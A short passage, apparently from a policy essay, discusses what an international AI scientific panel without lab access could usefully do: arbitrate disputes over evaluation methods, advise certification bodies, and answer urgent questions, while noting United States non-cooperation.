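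The panel has no laboratory and no right to see unreleased models, so it could not make a risk finding or overturn one. It would be more useful in disputes about method. If Canada and the United States disagreed about whether 500 failed hacking attempts were enough, the panel could explain what that result can establish. It could also advise a certification body on which tests were reliable enough to include in its standards, and help governments without testers understand other countries' reports.

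A yearly report would come too late for a dispute about a model due for release next month. The General Assembly could allow a few of the panel's members to answer urgent questions within two weeks, provided none of them had worked for the developer or its government. Getting the United States to cooperate would be harder. It voted against appointing the panel's first members in February 2026, and it has no duty to answer the panel's questions about an American model.
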